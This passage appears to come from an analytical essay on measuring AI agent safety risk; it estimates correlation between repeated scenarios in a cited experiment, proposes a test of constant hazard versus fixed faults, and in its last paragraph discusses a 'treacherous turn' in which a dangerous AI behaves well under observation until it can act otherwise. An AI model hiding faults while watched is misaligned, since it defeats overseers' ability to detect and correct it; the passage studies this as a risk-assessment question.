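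The safety experiment of Shen and colleagues also suggests that repetitions of the same scenario tend to have the same outcome. If GPT-5.5's 515 matched pairs were independent, the 95% interval would extend about 2.8 percentage points either side of 11.5%. If all five repetitions of each scenario had the same outcome, it would extend about 6.2 points. The published interval, which allows for dependence between repetitions, extends about 5.4 points. This implies a correlation of about 0.7 between repetitions, so a scenario that failed once would fail again nearly three times in four. A user who keeps giving the agent the same task would then face much of the risk from the start, while a user who gives it many different tasks would accumulate risk with each new one.

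A direct test would give several agents runs with 1, 10 and 100 sensitive actions, repeat each run, and record where each violation occurs. If the risk per action stayed the same among agents that had not yet committed a violation, and the violations occurred at different actions in each repeat, that would support a constant hazard. If the same agents failed at the same actions each time and the other agents committed no violations, that would support fixed faults.

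Even this test could miss a fault that an agent doesn't reveal under observation. The forum post mentions the possibility of a "treacherous turn", in which an AI system behaves well until it is in a position to do otherwise. Suppose 5% of systems are dangerous and each dangerous one reveals itself with probability 0.1 a day. After 30 days without an incident, the chance that a system is dangerous falls to 0.2%, but it stays at 5% if dangerous systems are waiting for a better opportunity.
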